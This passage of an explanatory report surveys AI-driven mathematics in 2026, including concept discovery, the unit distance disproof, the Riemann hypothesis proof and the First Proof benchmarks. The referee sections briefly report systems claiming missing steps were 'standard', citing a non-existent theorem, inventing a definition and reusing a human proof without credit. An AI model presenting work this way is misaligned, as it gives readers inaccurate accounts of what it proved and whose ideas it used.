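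When the models failed, they had usually still found a pattern. Astra typically gave a correct formula showing that the rows lie on two parallel lines but did not mention surfaces. In several runs Opus 4.8 connected the numbers to neighbouring fractions, a topic in number theory. The comparison with the multi-agent system is uneven because the models had to interpret the numbers as homology, whereas the system only had to produce a formula that people could interpret that way. Still, the models had a great deal of relevant knowledge and seldom connected it to the data without a strong hint.

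### A model finds the pattern and people frame the concept

Another approach deliberately leaves the last step to people. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians on problems about knots and symmetry. The mathematicians chose two sets of properties they suspected were related, and the team trained a neural network on many examples to predict one set from the other. If the predictions were better than chance, a relationship probably existed, and the team then measured which inputs most affected the predictions.

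The network learned to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, using geometric measurements of the space around the knot. Most of its accuracy came from three of these measurements. András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature, with an error limited by the volume of the space. They found counterexamples, then proved a corrected version with an extra geometric term.

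The other problem was a conjecture, about 40 years old, that certain polynomials in the theory of symmetry can be calculated from an unlabeled graph of points and arrows alone. A neural network predicted the polynomials well, and a particular few of the arrows affected its predictions most. Geordie Williamson saw in these arrows a way to split each graph into a cube of some dimension and a remainder. The team turned this "hypercube decomposition" into a formula for the polynomials that, if proved, would settle the conjecture for an important family of cases. Francesco Brenti and Mario Marietti, among others, have since written papers on hypercube decompositions.

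This is a new concept that mathematicians adopted, and a neural network was essential to finding it. But the network produced only predictions and a list of influential arrows. Williamson and his colleagues recognised what the arrows had in common, defined the decomposition and conjectured the formula.

### Criteria for discovery

Barkeshli and colleagues proposed ten criteria in April 2026 for calling a program an autonomous discoverer of mathematics. In shortened form, they are:

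1. It works in an open-ended language that can express new theorems, proofs and concepts.
2. It produces proofs that others can verify.
3. It can tell whether a theorem is new, in the sense of being hard to prove from what it already has.
4. It proposes new theorems and proves them.
5. It proposes new definitions.
6. It selects a small number of its proposals as discoveries.
7. It gives reasons for the selection, such as how much a theorem shortens other proofs.
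8. It produces a research programme as well as individual proofs.
9. Independent evidence, including human judgement, supports its choices.
10. When it runs in a loop on its own results, it keeps making discoveries without limit.

The fifth criterion is level 5 on the five-level scale, and AM met it in 1976, but most programs have struggled with the sixth to ninth. Under the third criterion, novelty is relative to the program's own knowledge, so rediscovering primes can count as a discovery for a program that started without numbers.

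Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models grade five systems against the list. All three graded Fermat as proposing new definitions and Minimo as not doing so. For AlphaEvolve, their grades on this point were yes, partly and no. Fermat scored highest overall. The grades are weak evidence because the graders often differed, and they measure what a system does, not how good its definitions are.

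Mathematicians care more about whether a concept is new to everybody and whether others then use it. The best-documented cases compare as follows.

| Program | Output | Already known? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | numbers with more divisors than any smaller one | yes, since 1915 | Lenat worked out a short theory |
| HR | refactorable numbers | yes, since 1990 | a few theorems by others |
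| Graffiti | inequalities between existing properties | often new | many published papers |
| Davies and colleagues' network | influential arrows | new | people defined hypercube decompositions, and others used them |
| Aggarwal and colleagues' system | b₁ and V − E + F | yes, since the 19th century | none, since it was a test |

None of these programs, working on its own, introduced a new concept that mathematicians then adopted. The prover Otter came close in a narrow sense when it found a single axiom that defines a group, but this was a new definition of a long-established concept.

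In August, King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, described the invention of concepts that a program's designers did not specify as a challenge that "remains unresolved". Aggarwal and colleagues, in their revision of 30 November 2026, credit AI with striking solutions to long-standing problems, but also with no new concept as clear and significant as homology or a group. Few human mathematicians have introduced a concept that meets this standard. New definitions also take years to be adopted, so a useful one from a 2026 system might not yet have had time to spread.

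The mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI, say that nobody yet has a test of an AI's ability to create concepts. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking how often people cite and use a concept that an AI has introduced. They also suggest training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found later. This would keep the answers out of its training data, which is difficult to ensure with current models. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested models trained after the first version of their paper appeared, most could recite details from it.

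## What was new in the AI proofs of 2026

Between June and early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked the problems by how often papers mention them and found that more were resolved in those six months than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The ranking measures fame, and the number of solutions does not indicate whether any of them needed a new idea.

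On 6 October OpenAI alone published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems in the release | 372, about 9% |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Special cases solved | 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
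| Counterexamples | 21% |
| With published prompts | 10 problems |
| Proofs withdrawn, proofs repaired | 3, 14 |

OpenAI says that one agent with one prompt produced almost every result, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each problem took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Grossman (2026), citing Retraction Watch in *Mathslopapocalypse*, reports that the withdrawals and repairs came within a day. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics. More than half the problems had no complete Lean proof, and OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". For the problems with complete Lean proofs, nobody had confirmed by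 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The success rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. The rate in an earlier announcement was 45 per cent. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 attempts shows how often the model failed, but not how OpenAI selected the problems.

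Leech and colleagues also count 90 solutions among the "top 500" open problems. Language models made this ranking by comparing problems in pairs, as ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) explains, so it is a weaker guide than djbinder's.

Both counts cast doubt on the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among djbinder's 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Finding out where the ideas came from requires looking at individual proofs.

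### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Square grids do well. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length 1. In a grid with spacing 1/5, each point away from the edge therefore has 12 neighbours at distance 1, of which four lie straight along the grid lines. Finer grids have more:

| Spacing | Neighbours at distance 1 | Points per unit square |
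|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 12 | 25 |
| 1/65 | 36 | 4,225 |
| 1/1,105 | 108 | 1,221,025 |

Each row adds another prime, first 5, then 13, then 17, and each new prime triples the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger, so the number of points grows much faster than the number of neighbours. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement is limited in this way, so that for any fixed ε > 0, n points have fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances once n is large enough.

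In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, with their individual comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

The proof starts from the grid, read as complex numbers. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is the step of length 1 above. In larger number systems, a single prime can split into many such pairs of factors. In a suitable system of degree 2f, the prime 101 splits into f pairs, so it does the work of f different primes and the denominators stay fixed. The points are numbers from this system, plotted in the plane, and the construction lets f grow without limit:

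```
number of points        ≤ A^f
2 × unit distances      ≥ B^f       with A and B fixed, and B > A
so unit distances       ≥ ½ · n^(1+ε)   where 1 + ε = log B / log A
```

In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is tiny, but any fixed positive ε refutes the conjecture.

Two things could spoil the argument. First, larger number systems usually become more spread out, which lowers B, but Golod and Shafarevich had shown that this does not happen in some infinite towers of number systems. Second, the products of factors of 101 need not correspond to actual numbers. They fall into a limited number of classes, and two products in the same class do give a number. There are far more products than classes, so by the pigeonhole principle many share a class. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar step for another purpose.

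Researchers in coding theory and sphere packing had also used such towers. According to Alon and colleagues, a new ingredient was letting the degree grow in this problem, whereas earlier work had counted such numbers in one fixed system. The model wrote the original proof in one attempt, and people then improved the explanation with OpenAI's Codex. The original proof needed many splitting primes, and after reading it, Will Sawin had the idea of using just one.

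The paper's contributors differ on how impressive the idea is. Noga Alon calls the achievement outstanding and the use of number theory "elegant and clever". Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid. He thinks people missed it because finding it required someone who had worked seriously on the problem, tried to disprove the conjecture, which Erdős believed, thought the grid could be generalised, and knew class field theory, the relevant branch of number theory.

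Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is about 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. The hint "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because almost nobody expected one to exist. A further hint would be to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. He guesses that the full list is short, and much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, without hesitation.

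An experiment supports the view that the idea was within reach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that worked on the same problem for 15 rounds and arrived at the central structure of the OpenAI proof in a 22-page draft. The researchers started this run after the solution was known, so they already knew the problem was worth the computing time.

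Others have taken up the method. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) appeared the same month, as did a disproof of a second conjecture that used a technique from the proof. Bloom expects number theorists to look for similar constructions elsewhere in geometry, though he notes that the result doesn't provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the original conjecture would probably have needed.

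### Gowers on the strengths of language models

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. A few days later Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that the most famous AI results had almost all been examples or counterexamples. One of the ten problems concerns the largest number of points that can all be joined to one another in k colours without creating a triangle of a single colour. Two colours are enough for five points, one for a ring through the points and the other for the remaining joins. Combining such colourings handles 25 points with four colours and 5^(k/2) points with k colours. OpenAI's model proved that the maximum eventually outgrows every exponential, although many people had expected it to grow exponentially.

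Gowers doubts that models have a special gift for finding counterexamples, partly because the term is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this is a claim that some starting number exists, but nobody would call that number a counterexample. Whether something counts as a counterexample also depends on what experts expected. Few had firmly believed that a non-sofic group, another of August's discoveries, could not exist, so Gowers calls it an example.

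He proposes another explanation. Models know a great deal of mathematics and work quickly, so they can try many fairly standard ideas until one succeeds. This approach suits many ways of finding examples, such as testing well-known objects or choosing one at random. People may still do better when a search has so many branches that it is manageable only with a good sense of whether one is making progress.

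Gowers's evidence is informal. Experts were often amazed by an AI solution and then decided that a specialist could have found it with one small hint. In his conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, the replies would contain a claimed reduction of his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He suggests testing his view on weaker models shielded from the literature, since otherwise an apparently deep idea may come from a paper in the training data.

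He also said he would change his mind if an AI proof surprised him as much as a 2016 proof about cap sets did. That proof gave a far better bound than earlier ones, by a method unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians rushed to use the method.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay from the same month, makes the stronger claim that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework. It sorts AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, a description that fits the unit distance proof. But both essays appeared before the autumn, and by October about four fifths of the results in OpenAI's release were not counterexamples.

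### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid that cannot be compressed:

```
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f
```

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. When ν is 0, the equations become the Euler equations. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

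If the equation allows a force f, one can choose a flow that blows up and define f as whatever makes the equation balance. In general f then blows up too, so the difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while f stays smooth.

In September, Tristan Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had found such a flow for the Euler equations. OpenAI announced one for Navier–Stokes the next day. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Guillen (2026) recounts that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on blowup earlier. Guillen sees this as support for his view that language models mainly help people use what other people have worked out.

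Live Science (2026) reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach and the agents carried it through for a harder equation. If OpenAI is right, its agents may have found the approach in the literature. Similarities between the two proofs would not show which account is correct, because both sides could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It is also unclear how well OpenAI's prose proof reflects the underlying idea, because Bastounis and colleagues object that it does not correspond to the Lean version.

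Without a force, f is 0 and the flow has to satisfy the equation exactly. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup in this case too, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations. Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that both proofs relied heavily on AI and have versions that a computer can check. The unforced result is stronger, but people and AI produced it together, so it is harder to say what the AI contributed.

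### The October proofs

The most surprising paper in OpenAI's October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The important zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. If no zero has a real part above β, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^β. For example, there are about 10³⁸ primes below 10⁴⁰, and the prediction is off by at most about 10³⁵ if β = 7/8 and about 10²⁰ if β = 1/2.

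Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a region at the edge of the critical strip, which gets thinner higher up the strip. The 199-page paper proved that no zero in the strip has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which play the role of the zeta function for primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistake in the statement.

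The decisive step was a new sieve, a method of estimating how many numbers remain after removing multiples of small primes. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. They also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had expected a proof to get this far and still stop short of the Riemann hypothesis. In Proofs and Prompts, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". These judgements can all be right, since a proof can reach a result nobody expected by joining tools experts already had.

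People apparently contributed little beyond the question, although OpenAI says this paper did not come from its standard procedure and so probably took far more computing. Four other papers in the release cite it, and at least one later paper builds on it. Less than seven weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis replaced the paper's bound of 7/8 with 1/2, so any lasting influence will have to come from the sieve.

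Another paper in the release may contain a new concept. A unique game is a list of conditions, such as x − y = 3 modulo 7, in which the value of one variable fixes the value of another. It is easy to tell whether all the conditions can hold together. The Unique Games Conjecture is, roughly, that it is extremely hard to tell games in which nearly all the conditions can hold from games in which almost none can. If it is true, the best known methods for many optimisation problems cannot be improved even slightly.

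Dana Moshkovitz has worked towards a proof of this conjecture for many years. In messages quoted in her husband's *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such a code turns a short answer into a long string, so that a test can detect a fake by reading a few symbols. The new one has a complicated recursive construction and differs from the long code and short code that researchers already used. The paper was too badly written for Moshkovitz to read without AI help, so she had GPT-6 Astra piece together the code's basic properties from claims scattered through the text. She still thinks there may be a proof using the half-space code, which she considers more natural.

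The proof of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions avoided a step that had blocked earlier attempts. The problem asks for a method that decides whether an equation such as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions (this one does, with x = 3 and y = 5). Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no method exists for whole-number solutions. They hoped to extend that result to fractions by using equations to define the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could. The new 62-page proof that no method exists for fractions does not need such a definition. It depends on two other new results in the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

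Some of the October proofs reused specialised human ideas in unexpected places. Roman Sauer sometimes replaces a manifold, a smooth space of any dimension, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and did not hold the reuse against them, since in his view each mathematician also has only a few tricks and keeps reusing them.

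The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. People have since begun to understand more of them. For example, outside researchers have re-proved the release's faster method of multiplying matrices, according to Andreas Maier's November article *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof has 175,187 files and also covers Dirichlet L-functions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also admitted that he had not mastered large parts of the argument.

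His note, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, traces the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about curves over finite number systems. In simplified form, the method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them:

```
a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity
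if it is zero at N points, with multiplicity M at each, then N × M ≤ D
so N ≤ D / M
```

The polynomial (t − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at t = 2. A higher multiplicity gives a better bound on N. Taking derivatives detects multiplicity in polynomials, but whole numbers have no derivatives, which was the obstacle to using the method on the Riemann hypothesis.

The decisive idea was to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift transfers a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another, and each lift in the chain stands in for one more order of multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting that a sum over prime powers up to X needs a chain of about √X lifts.

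By Alpöge's account, he combined two different ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to the real problem that resembled it. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied tens of steps as surprising as the one about √X. His account is the only direct evidence of who did what, because the Lean code does not record it. The announcement came a day after Anthropic, his employer, went public. Alpöge says the timing was a coincidence. His admission that he did not fully understand the proof makes it less likely that he understated his own part.

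Checks of the theorem are much stronger evidence than the note. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled every file, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and had Lean's kernel recheck everything. A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November.

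Four days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million in the original. Six kernels accepted it in Rubinstein's checks. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon simplify his proof, and the shorter version showed that most of the original code was not needed to express the ideas.

Most of the ingredients, including the theory of theta lifts, come from published number theory. Rubinstein has been writing an account in ordinary mathematical language with help from three AI systems, and his second draft lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The 265-page draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about a sum over prime powers. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The full argument for the inequality therefore still existed only as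 Lean code when he posted the draft on 22 November.

At that point, according to Maier, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Other AI work led up to the proof. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, with OpenAI's announcement of a determinant in the style of Stepanov, and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Mowshowitz mentions that Alessandro Masullo had also been trying a different route. Masullo has a 940-page manuscript but says it is far from ready.

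Until November, the famous problems AI had solved may have been just the ones that happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. This answers the worry about selection for at least one problem, but whether the method is new depends on what mathematicians find as they study the proof.

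### Where the proofs fall on the five-level scale

The table shows the highest level at which each proof clearly contributed. It leaves out the work of proving lemmas, though every proof required a lot of it.

| Result | Decisive step | Level | Use by others so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | number systems of growing degree | 4, by way of a construction (3) | a second disproof and sharper bounds |
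| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | a flow that blows up while its force stays smooth | 3; credit for the method is in dispute | unclear |
| Zero-free strip, October | a sieve that joins two methods | 4 | at least one later paper |
| Unique Games, October | a new recursive code | 3, possibly 5 | little, since few people understand it |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | theta lifts in place of multiplicity | 4, possibly 5 | a shorter proof, and lectures |

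The unforced Navier–Stokes proof is missing because too little is known about how Buckmaster, Alpöge and the AI divided the work.

Level 4 covers both new methods and new combinations of old ones, and much of the disagreement among experts is about the difference between the two. By Gowers's measure, the unit distance proof is a short series of hints, while Alon considers its choice of tools an outstanding achievement. The sieve in the October paper is new, but its role was to connect existing methods.

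The Unique Games code is the most likely to be a new definition, but an object used in only one proof is a small concept, like Aristotle's k√2/(2k − 1) for a two-player game. The code would become a larger concept if researchers proved other theorems about it or with it. They may have no reason to if Moshkovitz finds a proof that uses the half-space code instead.

The chain of theta lifts is a better candidate to become a concept that other people use, because it supplies a substitute for something whole numbers lack. For that to happen, someone would have to extract a general definition of multiplicity from the Lean code and apply it to another problem. Alpöge expects the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. That would be an early test.

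## Tests that look beyond whether a proof is found

Most of the famous AI proofs of 2026 did not come from controlled tests. Tao listed the gaps in such evidence in a 2026 lecture, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Companies publish successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost. Outsiders do not know how much people guided the model and cannot easily tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

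Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark deals with all of these gaps except the last. They fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle each one in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra settled 3 per cent and the other four settled none.

Some other tests in 2026 examined whether the arguments were new, whether people could read them, and whether they credited earlier work. A count of solved problems does not measure these qualities.

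### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026. Its research questions come from results that mathematicians needed in their own work and have proved but never made public.

The first ten questions were lemmas from the team's own unreleased papers, and anyone had a week to try them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that about five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared correct, and that together the companies solved up to eight of the problems. Public models had solved two in the team's own trials, and outside groups that linked several models together added one more. The mathematician Daniel Litt said the models had also "produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Nobody formally graded the answers or checked how much people had helped, and OpenAI acknowledges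 in its *First Proof submissions* that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages and recorded in advance what was new in their argument and how hard it had been to find. The organisers tried the problems on several public models, which solved none of the final ten. They then gave four systems 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, which were labelled with random animal names.

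Referees chose among "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions and rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not score below minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were poor. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was correct or easy to fix.

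For the third batch, in October, the organisers allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages and introduced negative scores, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. The table combines the June decisions with First Proof's (2026) October results and the scores that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces from the full October report. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work.

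| Batch | System | Main model | Solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA's harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one prompt | itself | 5 |
| June | Momus, Princeton's harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 |
| October | MerLean, a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 4 |
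| October | Siege, Anthropic's harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize, a harness | Kimi K3, open-weight | 0 |

ProofCouncil might have scored seven in June, but errors on OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering one problem. Siege answered only five problems in October and got three right. The June and October batches contain different problems, so the rise in scores is only a rough measure of progress. Over the same period, the cost fell from $117 to $36 for a single OpenAI model and from about $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil.

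### What the referees noticed

The June referees often found routine steps worked out in great detail and the hardest step missing. Some solutions claimed that the hard step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain it. On a problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper of Guth's, which contains no such theorem. Momus made up a definition of the central concept in a problem about operator algebras.

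A problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov tested whether a system could see a connection. Some coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. For which p does the total weight of the heads reach p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? The value 0.4 fails because, with three coins of equal weight, at least two must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is 0.352.

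The two mathematicians had only a partial answer. Their main idea was to link the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many groups of numbers from a list have a nonnegative sum. Known results about that conjecture settle the question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. None of the four systems made the link. However, ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 2/k with k at least 6, a result the referees believed was new. Its main tool was a case of the same conjecture in a different form.

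Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of his own theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He changed the setting so that nobody could just quote the theorem, and wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness reused even his labels T, B, D and H without citing his paper, which the organisers said would count as plagiarism in a human submission. But the second half of ProofCouncil's solution contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

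The strongest solution in June answered a question about a heat equation with random forcing. The question's contributors had needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise to solve it. ProofCouncil proved the result by a different route, with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

Referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 June solutions. They could not always tell whether a system had copied an idea or found it independently. On a logic problem, they saw close parallels with work by the mathematician Turetsky, which two of the correct solutions did not mention. The October referees graded attribution and exposition separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received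 negative average scores, mainly because of weak exposition.

### The part of research that First Proof leaves out

Abouzaid and colleagues describe mathematical research as a cycle in which people ask questions, develop definitions and frameworks, and prove the answers. They consider finding good conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving. But they test only proofs, because they have no concrete proposals for measuring the other parts.

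One of their June problems depends almost entirely on a definition. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a new kind of space, built from the ways of joining letters in a word to their inverses with arcs. The question was whether one can always shrink this space to a point. Sarkar wrote that the definition was the new part, and that the space's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition. He and his colleagues spent two or three hours trying to prove part of the claim, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

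All four systems, including Momus, which solved nothing else, also found counterexamples. They could evidently work with a definition that was in no textbook, but the test does not show whether any of them could have thought of it.

### Reproving Euclid

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined how models use definitions and earlier results that they are given. The researchers asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms (which Euclid divides into postulates and common notions) and earlier propositions it could cite, but not the human proof.

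The researchers then compared each proof's citations with those in Heath's classic English translation, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here is a made-up example with two proofs:

```
proof A cites        Postulate 1, Proposition 1.4, Proposition 1.5
proof B cites        Postulate 1, Proposition 1.4, Definition 1.15, Common notion 1

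in both              2
in at least one      5
Jaccard similarity   2/5 = 0.4
```

The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. Runs of the same model should agree somewhat, but different models were also more similar to one another than to Heath.

About 40 per cent of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 47.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 13 per cent in Heath. Heath's proofs contain 1,889 citations in total, while the Opus runs averaged about 3,575 and Fable and Astra each made more than 4,900. Li and colleagues call the models' style "building from the ground up".

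Their example is Proposition 5.18, which in modern notation states that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Heath's proof argues by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions about ratios. The AI proof cites none of them, so the similarity is 0. It returns to Euclid's definition, under which a/b = c/d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma is larger than, equal to or smaller than nb exactly when mc is larger than, equal to or smaller than nd. A direct check from this definition needs only two cases:

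```
compare m(a + b) with nb, and m(c + d) with nd

n > m     the same as comparing ma with (n − m)b, and mc with (n − m)d;
          the results agree because a/b = c/d
n ≤ m     m(a + b) is larger than nb, and m(c + d) is larger than nd
```

This proof is short and arguably clearer than an argument by contradiction, so working from foundations is not always a fault. But an established result saves later work only if later proofs cite it. When a model took a different route from Heath, about 47 per cent of its extra citations were to statements that Heath's proof already depended on indirectly, so the model had often gone back to the statements used to prove the theorems that Heath cites.

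When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its habit of returning to foundations barely changed, with an effect of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. A system with this habit might make little use even of a good concept, including one it had introduced itself. The habit is not an absolute limit, however, since the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem built many layers of theory and relied on them.

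Part of the gap between 40 and 13 per cent probably arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath leaves many obvious steps without a reference. An AI judge found that about 68 per cent of the Opus proofs followed Heath's reasoning and differed only in how detailed their citations were. The difference remains when definitions and axioms are left out, because the models still tended to cite earlier propositions than Heath did.

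Heath is also the only human in the comparison. Two mathematicians working independently might agree no better than 0.37, but nobody has measured that for these propositions. The models almost certainly saw Euclid's proofs in training, which should have made their citations more like Heath's, so memory does not explain the gap. The *Elements* is a small, elementary system whose results are all close to the axioms, and Li and colleagues note that the pattern may not hold in modern mathematics or in formal proofs. The models could cite only Euclid's definitions, so the experiment could not show them introducing a new one.

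### Scoring novelty and readability

The simplest automatic test of novelty is whether a theorem is missing from Mathlib. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that this test counts trivial statements as new if nobody has added them, as well as published theorems that nobody has formalised.

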